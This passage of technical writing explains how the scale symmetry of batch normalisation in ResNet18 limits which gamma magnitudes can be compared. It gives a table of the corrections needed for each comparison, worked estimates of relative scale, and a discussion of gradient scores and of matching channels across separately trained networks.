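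Other recent work uses the symmetry for different purposes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses it to help estimate how well a network will do on new data. *Contraction-Gauge Preconditioning for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (2026) cites Nagel and colleagues alongside OSTQuant, a 2025 method that prepares language models for quantisation with scaling and orthogonal transformations, such as rotations. A rotation mixes channels, which would change ResNet18's function because of its ReLUs.

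### Which magnitudes can be compared

Raw scales are directly comparable when they write to the same channel of the residual stream within one group, because they share a unit. If channel 7 has a last γ of 0.4 in block 1.0 and 0.1 in block 1.1, the first block's contribution to it varies four times as much as the second's. All other comparisons need more information:

| Comparison | What it needs besides the raw magnitudes |
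|---|---|
| Last scales of different channels in one layer | The standard deviation of each channel's input |
| Inner scales in one layer | The weights that the next convolution applies to each channel |
| Filter sizes in one layer | The spread of each channel that the filters read |
| Last scales in different groups | The standard deviation of each channel's input |
| Separately trained networks | The corrections above, and a way of matching channels |

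For the last scales, this correction gives the relative scale, which is the γ the channel would have if it were rescaled so that its input had a standard deviation of 1. Calculating this exactly for a simple block requires images, but the file is enough for a rough estimate. The input to block 2.1 is the sum of two normalised values from block 2.0, passed through a ReLU. If their scales are 0.3 and 0.4 and they are uncorrelated, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The ReLU reduces this to about 0.29 if the sum follows a bell curve centred on zero. A last γ of 0.1 in block 2.1 then gives a relative scale of about 0.34. Rescaling the channel multiplies all three scales by the same factor, so it doesn't change the estimate. The same calculation works for blocks 3.1 and 4.1.

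Rescaling a single inner channel doesn't change the product of its γ and the norm of its outgoing weights. This product can only be compared between channels in the same layer, because the next normalisation removes the layer's overall scale. Filter sizes don't measure how much each channel contributes, even when corrected for the spread of the inputs, because normalisation cancels them too.

Rescaling a channel also rescales its activations, so measuring activations instead of weights doesn't remove the dependence on scale. Bartoldson and colleagues ranked channels by average activation in most of their ResNet18 experiments because filter weights leave out the bypass. Gradient scores, which multiply γ by its gradient, stay the same under rescaling. If γ is 0.1 and its gradient is −2, the product is −0.2. Multiplying γ by 4 without changing the network's function gives 0.4 and a gradient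 of −0.5, so the product is still −0.2. This may be one reason why these scores predicted the effect of removing a channel so much better than γ did.

Channels in separately trained networks can't be matched by number. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights also preserves the function, so channel 25 of one copy of ResNet18 has no special connection to channel 25 of another. One can match channels by their responses to the same images, or compare only statistics that don't depend on numbering, such as the correlation between relative scale and M in each copy. Even then, a difference in raw magnitudes may come from the training recipe, and some differences have no effect on the output. For example, if a channel's ReLU always returns zero, the weights applied to its output can have any size.
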